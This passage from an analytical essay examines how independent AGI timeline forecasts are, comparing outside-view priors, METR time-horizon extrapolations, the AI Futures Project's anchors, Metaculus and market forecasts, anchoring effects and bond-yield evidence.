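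Other versions use the biological anchors directly. One assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run matches the computation of a human lifetime. Another assumes the same for the computation of evolution and ignores all failures before training runs reached 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. They give 12% and 18% chances of AGI by 2036, averaged over the two spending forecasts. Davidson called these hypotheses highly speculative but included them partly because their results were broadly similar to his others, which seemed to "increase the robustness of the findings." But some of the similarity comes from using the same price and spending forecasts as his other computation-based calculations.

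Averaging the computation versions gives about 15%. For his central estimate, Davidson initially put 30% weight on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of versions that had given AGI a high chance of arriving by 2020. The result is 7.5%, which he reports as about 8%. Even his most aggressive settings give 18% by 2036 and 35% by 2100.

Of the 30 percentage points of weight on computation, 25 go to versions that use biological anchors. Davidson's prior therefore partly overlaps with Cotra's model, which brings their forecasts closer together. When he left out computation and weighted calendar years and research effort equally, the chance by 2036 was about 6%, slightly further from Cotra's forecast.

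### Insights and economic phases

Epoch AI's review includes two other outside-view models with medians after 2100. One is based on a count of insights. Its builders listed discoveries at least as significant as long short-term memory, a 1990s neural network design for processing sequences, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. They combined this rate with a probability distribution for the share of necessary insights that researchers have already found. The straight line could be wrong in either direction, because the remaining insights may be harder to find or a larger field may find them faster. When weighting the models, Epoch AI's staff gave this one only 3%.

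The other model comes from Erdil's essay *Phase transitions and AGI*, written for a Metaculus contest. It uses the economist Robin Hanson's division of economic history into foraging, farming and industry. World output doubled about 8.9 times during the foraging phase and 7.5 times during farming, and it has doubled about 10 times so far under industry. Erdil forecast when the industrial phase would end, and thought AI would be the most likely cause if that happened within a century or so.

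Erdil considered it rather optimistic to assume that the chance of a transition stays constant at about 10% per doubling of the world economy. Even on that assumption, the median is about seven more doublings, or about 140 years, since the economy doubles roughly every 20 years. Past transitions gave less than half a doubling time of warning, so he didn't count the lack of visible change as evidence against a transition this century.

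These two models and Davidson's prior are mathematically similar. Davidson shows that Laplace's rule is closely related to the Pareto distribution, a curve with a very long tail, and that his own distributions approach a Pareto after enough failures. The insights model uses a Pareto distribution by default, and Erdil used one in the first version of his model.

Erdil preferred a second version with a thinner tail, but it leads to a similar formula. The chance that the industrial phase ends within t more doublings is

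1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + t))<sup>2</sup>,

where 26.4 is the total number of doublings in all three phases. Davidson's calendar-year formula with f = 1/300 can be written as 1 − 363/(363 + m). In both, the chance of success in the next period falls as the wait goes on, and a good deal of probability remains for the distant future. This shared form probably accounts for some of the three models' close agreement, so together they are worth fewer than three independent forecasts.

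### An outside view with an early date

Roodman's extrapolation of world output shows that an outside view can also give an early date. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay published by Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) studied the growth of human society over many millennia. He explains that growth might speed up because a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and so may double faster. If growth keeps speeding up in this way, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman calls this an explosion, though nobody expects output to become literally infinite. Roodman (2026) puts the median year for an explosion at 2047 and calls one "all but inevitable" if the fitted model is right. He also thinks the result suggests that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries imply.

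Roodman's dates, which Karnofsky gave as 2043 to 2065, seem at first to be the best independent support for the survey and biological anchors forecasts. Roodman used no estimates of brain computation or AI progress, and his method could have given a date in almost any century.

The support is weaker than it looks, because an early date depends on which curve a forecaster fits to the past. Erdil used much the same economic history as Roodman but reached a far later date, because he treated growth as a series of separate phases and Roodman treated it as one continuous acceleration. In the comments on *Phase transitions and AGI*, Erdil accepted that AI could speed growth up again, but he expected another phase that would eventually end rather than an explosion.

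The curve also needs something to keep growth accelerating. For most of history, more output allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas. That loop weakened when greater wealth no longer led people to have more children. A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* pointed out that economist Michael Kremer's similar 1993 model fits population growth from as far back as a million years ago until a couple of centuries ago, but not since. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* replies that the most plausible growth models explain why growth has not sped up since 1880 and still predict acceleration if more output again leads to more people.

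AI that could do the work of researchers would restore the loop, but the history of world output contains no evidence about when such AI will exist. Roodman's date therefore assumes that AI, or something with the same effect, arrives in time. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, one participant warned that a model becomes less certain the further economists extend it beyond what it was designed to explain. His opponent answered that acceleration on this scale has happened before, with farming and with industry. Both points are fair, but neither helps estimate the date.

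### Should the late dates count against the others?

Erdil argued that they should. He agreed that the world looked roughly as it would if a transition were two to five doublings away, which he considered broadly consistent with biological anchors. But he objected that the biological anchors forecast ignored how unlikely an early transition was to begin with. His preferred model gives a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings, or about 40 years. To raise that to 50%, the evidence would have to be about six times as likely if the transition comes by then as if it comes later. He thought progress in AI was much weaker evidence than that.

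The alternative is to treat these priors as starting points. Davidson presents his that way and lists evidence that should change it. He says that anyone who trusts expert surveys or Cotra's model should raise the probability of AGI, while the gap between existing systems and AGI should lower it for the next few years. His calculation ignores AI progress that falls short of AGI, so it counts 2021 to 2025 as five years of failure. Because AGI didn't arrive by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%.

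The second reading is more convincing. Davidson's estimate would have fallen by the same amount if AI had made no progress in those five years. The calendar-year version would have given a late date anyway, since no choice of f puts its median in the 2050s. By 2023, Erdil's own dates were also much earlier than his model's, and he gave a median of 40 years for the automation of remote jobs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he rejected a different extrapolation, which is based on the share of the economy that AI has automated and would put full automation centuries away. He still thought people who expected it by 2027 or 2030 were extrapolating too freely.

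A low starting point does make the independence of the other methods more important. Raising Davidson's 13% probability of AGI by 2060 to 50% takes evidence about 6.7 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. In the earlier example, one method's answer multiplied the odds by about 2.7. Two equally reliable methods that both point to 2060 would multiply the odds by about 7 if they were independent, which is just enough, but by only 2.7 if the second method simply repeated the first.

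| Starting probability | Two methods repeating one source | Two independent methods |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 13% (Davidson's prior) | 28% | 52% |

Someone who starts at 50% ends up thinking AGI by 2060 is likely whether or not the two methods are independent, but someone who starts from Davidson's prior should put the probability slightly above 50% only if they are independent.

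## Do benchmark and usage trends give a separate date?

Forecasters who extrapolate benchmarks start from what AI systems can already do, which Davidson's prior leaves out. They also don't need brain estimates or a survey of researchers, so their dates could be the independent evidence that someone with a low prior is missing. The most widely used data are METR's time horizons. In 2026 the AI Futures Project added usage trends in how much AI speeds up programmers and how much customers pay for it.

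### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with more than a hundred automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, or an estimate where it has no reliable timings. An AI model then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results, which gives a predicted chance of success for any task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is shorter.

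The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI spends on them. AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks at the horizon length, rather than being 50% on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

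METR then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks.

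METR needed the harder tasks because the best models had outgrown the old ones. It considered any figure above 16 hours on the old set unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. (Cotra now works at METR.)

### How the threshold sets the date

If the horizon keeps doubling every d months, the number of months until it reaches H hours is

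d × log<sub>2</sub>(H / 27).

A working month of about 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, or about 9 months at the current pace. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months.

| Required 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |
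| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | October 2029 | June 2032 |

At the current pace, each tenfold increase in the threshold adds a year.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much the choice of threshold matters. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. With a constant doubling time, the lower threshold alone would bring the date forward by six to nine months, which is between a third and a half of the total change.

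Errors in the measurements matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current pace that would shift the date by only about four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

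It is less clear that a straight extrapolation is right. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the historical growth was therefore easier than the plot suggests. Outside that range, multiplying human time by a given factor adds roughly the same amount of difficulty each time, which supports extrapolation over the lengths that METR has tested, but year-long tasks are far beyond those lengths.

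Forecasters also disagree about whether growth will speed up or slow down. An AI that matched people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never produces, and that is a reason to expect growth to speed up eventually. But *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) took up a sizable share of spending on computation. METR's November figure of tenfold a year shows no slowdown yet.

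### Which tasks does the trend describe?

A model's horizon depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks for randomly selected work inside AI companies. If those ratios still held in November, models would reach a one-year horizon in about June 2027 on easily checked software tasks and in early 2029 on ordinary company work.

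Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap with ordinary work is far larger. He derived 80% horizons from a general capability score and compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. When he matched the comparison to particular models, the derived horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the most advanced AI on 1 September, he derived a horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

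Some of that gap comes from how the 26.7-hour figure was derived. METR's 27-hour horizon in November was for 50% success, and an 80% horizon is always shorter, so 26.7 hours at 80% is probably well above what METR would have measured for public models in September. Naam is still right that tasks a computer can score are a biased sample of work, and METR accepts this. Its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and its researchers found that AI does worse on messier ones.

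METR's November report included some work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. But the staff rated newer models as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is an improvement, but we can't calculate a doubling time from three or four grades given by a panel of judges.

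Adding more benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of AI ability sped up at about the time reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. If progress on these measures sped up for the same reason, and they all favor tasks that are easy to check, their agreement can't show that the trend extends to other work.

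### Three anchors for one model

The AI Futures Project's model simulates the growth of effective compute, including the effect of AI on AI research. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published on 16 August, sets the effective compute needed for an automated coder in three ways, called anchors, to avoid relying on time horizons alone.

For the time-horizon anchor, the authors fit a curve relating METR's horizons to effective compute, choose a horizon, and read off the compute.

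The revenue anchor relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points so far, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. They expected growth to slow soon, so they used median rates of five- to sevenfold a year instead of the tenfold that Anthropic had sustained. A tenfold rise in revenue takes 12 months at the observed rate but 17 months at fivefold a year.

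The authors prefer the coding speed-up anchor. A speed-up of 1x means that AI makes no difference to programmers, so the anchor tracks the extra speed, which is the speed-up minus one. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the speed-up would be 2x in August 2026, that an automated coder would require 20x, and that the extra speed would double every five months. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

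The required speed-up is easier to guess than the required time horizon, and errors in it matter less. The model's own median requirement was 32x, which delays the date by less than four months. The present speed-up and its growth rate are harder to estimate. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole.

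| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Requirement of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Speed-up already 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up only 1.04x | 44 | about May 2030 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

Kokotajlo wrote that the three anchors had given "basically the same answer, independently." He had guessed the parameters without working out in his head what dates they implied, and the group calculated the dates afterward. He took the agreement as some reason for more confidence and narrowed his forecast slightly.

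### Were the three answers independent?

The anchors do rely on different measurements, and an error in one wouldn't cause errors in the others. METR's tasks may be too tidy, employees may overrate how much AI helps them, and revenue depends on how much computation a company reserves for its customers. The speed-up anchor also helps with the doubt that prompted it, which was whether Kokotajlo's one-year time horizon was a bad guess. If that guess had been badly wrong, an anchor that doesn't use horizons would probably have given a different date.

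But the measurements give a date only after someone chooses the parameters, and Kokotajlo chose all of his own. He had already published a median of mid-2028. The employee surveys implied that the extra speed was doubling about every two months, or every 3.5 months after correcting for an unusually strong Anthropic model. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who sensed slower growth. That moved the simple calculation's result from November 2027 to May 2028, close to his existing median. He had a good reason to discount the surveys, since employees may exaggerate, but someone steering toward their earlier estimate could have given the same reason.

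The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and said they did their best not to look at results while choosing values. The one exception they gave was Lifland, who saw the simplified speed-up model's results before setting his own speed-up parameters. This doesn't directly affect Kokotajlo's three answers, but it could have affected them indirectly, because he gave weight to Lifland's opinion on the doubling time. The update doesn't say whether Lifland formed that opinion before or after seeing the results.

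All three anchors also use the same model of effective compute. An error in its figure for current growth would largely cancel out, because each anchor is fitted to current trends. But the anchors also share its forecast of how that growth will change. Growth could slow if companies can't keep buying chips at the same rate, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research. A mistake about either would move all three dates in the same direction.

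Nobody can measure how strongly the three errors are correlated. By the earlier formula, the anchors would count as 1.5 independent forecasts if the correlation were 0.5, and about 1.2 if it were 0.8. Those figures can justify Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence, though the word "independently" is too strong. His co-authors were more cautious. Lifland set his forecast date later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

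### What happened in November

Less than three months later, new evidence contradicted the shared model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the AI Futures Project to estimate that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is a much bigger effect than a 1.7x speed-up in labor. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had in August given less than a 4% chance of an overall speed-up that large by November. They couldn't determine why the model had been wrong. The agreement among the anchors hadn't revealed the error, because all three relied on that model for the effect of AI on research.

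The new evidence is uncertain. METR estimated that the overall acceleration was about twofold, but it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3-fold to threefold. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

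Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Simple model by Davidson, if software progress alone can sustain an explosion | some time in 2027 |
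| Growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported labor speed-up | mid-2028 |

These dates all fall within about a year and a half of each other, and they are for a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. But one team assembled all six, and much of the data concerns a single company, so they are weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be. The earliest date also depends on METR's estimate being right.

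Other forecasters used the same report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, described a strong update toward shorter timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had moved many people the same way. Treating each of their new dates as separate evidence would count METR's report several times. METR's own forecasting isn't fully separate from the AI Futures Project's either. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

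Data from other companies would be a better check. Naam found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had implied. He discusses the possible reply that Anthropic is far ahead. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, so nobody outside the company can tell.

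## Do prediction platforms and markets follow published reports?

Several forecasters who read METR's November report closely changed their forecasts in response. Prediction platforms collect answers from a much larger crowd. The crowd's dates are a check on the published forecasts if its members form their own views, but not if they mostly read the same reports and shift their dates to match.

### How Metaculus gets a date

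Each participant on Metaculus enters a probability distribution over arrival dates and can change it at any time. The site averages everyone's latest distribution, giving much more weight to recent ones. It ranks forecasters from the one who updated longest ago (rank 1) to the one who updated most recently, and weights rank n in proportion to e<sup>√n</sup>. The published median comes from this average.

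On a question with 1,900 forecasters, the 60 who updated most recently get about half the weight. The forecast date therefore responds quickly to news, but a burst of newcomers can also move it even if no existing forecaster has changed their mind. When the date on one AI question dropped by several years in April 2022, the number of people forecasting on it had grown by a quarter in a month.

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. The one on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to do well on the SAT's math section and explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The system must also work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to and pass a typed Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a competition that no longer exists.

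A "general" AI must meet four conditions, most of which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces. It must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as an AI. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

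An AI could run a research laboratory and still fail this test because of the model car. It could also pass without being able to manage a project lasting months, since none of the conditions covers that. The weakly general question was still open in the second half of 2026, long after AI systems had begun doing research mathematics, so its forecasters also have to guess when someone will choose to run an old set of tests on one system.

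### Markets in AGI

People on Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Manifold uses play money and lets anyone write a question. One of its markets, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copies the Metaculus question and its conditions. The creator of another, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, based the deadline on the Metaculus forecast at the time, which was 18 October 2025. Traders on these markets start from the Metaculus question or its answer, so their prices are a poor check on either.

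Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money. According to TechBullion, Kalshi traders gave a 40% chance in January 2026 that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030, and Polymarket traders gave 9% for AGI by 2027. The Kalshi figure covers only OpenAI, so the chance that any developer achieves AGI by 2030 should be higher.

### Why distant questions reward accuracy poorly

Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) can stay open until December 2199, so a participant who correctly expects AGI in 2080 will probably never see their score. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament dealt with this problem by rewarding participants on long-range questions for how well they predicted one another's forecasts. This gave them a reason to think hard in 2022, but it didn't reward them for being right about the future.

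Markets have a different problem, because a bet ties up money. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 20 years if AGI has arrived by then, and safe bonds pay 4% a year. A trader who puts the chance at 50% should pay at most 23 cents to bet either for or against AGI, since 23 cents in bonds would grow to 50 cents. This trader therefore has no reason to bet when the contract's price is between 23 and 77 cents. With a four-year wait, the range narrows to between 43 and 57 cents. Some platforms pay interest on open bets, which narrows it further. But a trader who expects AGI to kill everyone, or to make everyone rich, still has little use for the winnings.

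Somebody then has to decide whether AGI has arrived. Metaculus accepts a direct demonstration or a credible statement from the developers. If people dispute it, the question's author votes along with two AI experts the author chooses. One trader refused to bet on the Manifold market about 2025 because it relied on agreement among "industry experts," whom the trader considered biased. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that the resolution criteria on prediction markets and Metaculus constantly catch people out.

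Weak rewards also leave contradictions uncorrected. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was September 2027, and its median time from then to superintelligence was 28 months. Together these imply superintelligence in about January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians of separate questions don't have to add up exactly, and far fewer people had answered the superintelligence question. But readers of Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, had pointed out a similar contradiction more than three years earlier.

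### The dates since 2020

TechBullion describes the Metaculus median as falling from about 2070 to 2033 in less than six years, but the decline was less direct than that.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet asked |
| August 2020 | about 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
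| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | July 2031 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | | November 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median date for weakly general AI moved 15 years later between August 2020 and October 2021, then 19 years earlier over the next twelve months. Trends in these medians have been unreliable. In March 2023, one of Leong's readers fitted a straight line to the general AI forecasts and found that the predicted arrival date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. Fitting only the forecasts made since 2022 gave 31 October 2023.

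Some of the movement can be explained by time passing, without any new evidence. In July 2025, Metaculus gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 28 December 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. It did not arrive by the December date. Removing the 25% assigned to that period and rescaling the rest puts the median some time in 2028, and by June 2026 the median on Metaculus was 23 June 2028.

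### Reports, releases and shifts

Cotra circulated the biological anchors report in September 2020. Over the next year the Metaculus dates drifted later, and by early 2022 the forecast for general AI was 2057, not far from her model's 2052. The report's influence on forecasters could explain the drift. OpenAI's failure to release a successor to GPT-3 that year could also explain it, although another of Leong's readers objected that 2021 had been full of research showing that larger models work better.

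In spring 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 appeared within about ten days, and the weakly general date dropped from the early 2040s to 2033. Cotra published her revised personal median of 2040 that August. Hadshar recorded that the Metaculus date for general AI was also 2040 by the end of October. The match may reflect shared evidence rather than copying, because the weakly general date had fallen before Cotra's revision appeared, and she had seen the same new models as everyone else. The fall to 2031 came over the following winter, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. The Decoder named advances in language models as the probable cause.

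In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Jamie Harris wrote in *How did Leopold do?* (2026) that it had influenced many people's thinking about timelines, including his own. Metaculus opened a series of seven questions based on the essay, Metaculus' *Situational Awareness* (2024), but said this was not an endorsement. Forecasters there certainly knew of the essay, yet their median date for general AI was only three months earlier at the start of 2025 (July 2031) than in spring 2023 (October 2031).

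The best test of whether the platform follows reports is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, attributes the excitement of early 2025 to both the scenario and OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. But OpenAI had announced both models by December 2024, and the platform's median date for general AI had already fallen to April 2030 in February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared. By the end of October, the median had risen by more than three years. The scenario may have lowered it briefly in between, but the effect didn't last.

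Wiblin says the dates moved later because training on easily checked problems, such as mathematics and coding, had not made AI much better at messier work. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also shifted toward later dates, partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed possible. These people could all have changed their forecasts without copying one another, because they had seen the same disappointing progress that year.

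Opinion turned again when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made coding agents useful. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" in October 2025 but was amazed two months later, after trying the new ones. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April 2026, but the Metaculus median for general AI moved five months later between March and June. It then moved more than two years earlier. Wiblin thinks the mood about AI has swung somewhat independently of the technology since 2021.

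A report can't have caused a shift that came before it, and a later shift may be due to the report, to whatever prompted the report, or to neither. Comments from users who say they changed their forecast after reading something are better evidence of influence, though they come only from people who choose to explain themselves. The factors that users list on the general AI question are mostly events, such as a war over Taiwan or the AI bubble bursting, rather than other people's forecasts.

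No published study isolates the effect of any one report on these medians. Metaculus could try to measure this because it has a dated record of each person's forecasts. An analyst could separate newcomers from existing forecasters and check who changed their forecasts in the days after a report. A better test would be to show the report to a random half of participants.

### Anchoring

People's estimates also move toward numbers that carry no information. In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was above or below that number, then asked them to estimate the share. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, a shift equal to 36% of the difference between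 the two numbers. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

Experience reduces anchoring only a little. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had real estate agents and business students value a house after inspecting it and reading a brochure with a high or low asking price. The agents' valuations shifted by 41% of the difference in asking price, compared with 48% for the students. Unlike the students, the agents denied that the asking price had influenced them.

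If AI forecasters responded as strongly as the people who watched the wheel, those who read a report giving 2027 would forecast dates about eight years earlier than those who read one giving 2050. The effect is probably smaller for people who have followed the subject for years and read both reports. A well-argued report can also justify changing a forecast, unlike a number from a wheel. But forecasters usually learn to resist bad cues by being scored, and nobody has yet been scored on the date of AGI.

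The strongest anchor for Metaculus users is probably the site's own median, which they can see before they answer. The site also puts news stories beside its questions. On 30 October 2025, the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) linked to a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028.

### What interest rates imply

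Bond investors have far more money at stake than anyone on these platforms, and most of them have never answered a question about AGI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in January 2023 that their prices nevertheless contain a forecast. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save. If they expect it to kill them, they also have less reason to save. In either case lenders should demand more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. In the standard formula, the real rate is roughly

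ρ + θg + δ,

where ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and explosive growth of 30% gives 31%.

Investors are unsure whether any of this will happen, which makes the expected effect much smaller. For example, a 30-year bond might normally pay 2% a year above inflation. If there is a chance p that everyone will be either dead or too rich to care about the payment by the time the bond matures, investors should pay only 1 − p times the usual price.

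| Chance of either outcome within 30 years | Real yield |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.4% |

Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5% when the three economists first made the argument, and around 2.5% for much of 2025. In this example, a 26% chance would add that one percentage point. But government borrowing and central banks' efforts to control inflation also affect real rates, so we can't infer the 26% from bond yields. The yields are still evidence against the idea that investors were nearly certain of a transformation within a decade or two.

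Low interest rates might only show that investors have not thought about AI timelines. A trader who has thought about them and bets against long-term bonds may wait years for a profit that arrives when money is least useful. People who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more, which would push rates down. Chow and his co-authors reply that anyone confident of short timelines could borrow heavily now, and that few people do.

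In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, this means investors became less optimistic about growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Metaculus forecasters moved their dates earlier after some of those releases, so on this evidence bond traders form their views separately. Bond yields are also a much vaguer measure of expectations about AI, and they don't give a year for its arrival.

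High spending on AI doesn't show what year superintelligence would arrive either. Wiblin puts the industry's capital investment at perhaps $600 billion in 2026, and thinks it could pay off without superintelligence if revenue trends last a couple more years.

### Who is trading?

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket can profit by betting against a popular report that is wrong, which should make them more independent than people who forecast for reputation. This incentive works best on questions that settle within months. AI may also account for an increasing share of the trading. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a startup founder describes an AI forecaster that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. By November, such systems matched or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Most of them are ChatGPT, Claude or a similar model with added research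 tools. Even if two traders using these systems have never read the same report, their models have probably drawn on some of the same ones.

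## Do the methods share an assumption about computing power?

Forecasters who never read one another's work can still make the same mistake if their methods rely on the same assumption. The most likely shared assumption is that computing power will keep growing quickly. Some forecasters enter a growth rate into a spreadsheet, while others assume fast growth without choosing a rate.

### Where computation enters each method

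The biological anchors model and the AI Futures Model both use growth in computation as an explicit input. Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates how much training an AI would need for its scientific writing to be indistinguishable from a person's, instead of using a comparison with the brain. But it then combines that estimate with projections of investment, hardware and algorithms, much as Cotra did in the biological anchors model.

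People who extrapolate METR's time horizons don't use computing power as an input, but the trend may depend on it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared the time horizons of OpenAI's models with the computing power OpenAI used for training and experiments. Both grew exponentially between 2018 and 2025, at nearly the same rate. Anyone who extends the time-horizon trend therefore assumes either that computing power will keep growing too or that the trend doesn't depend on it.

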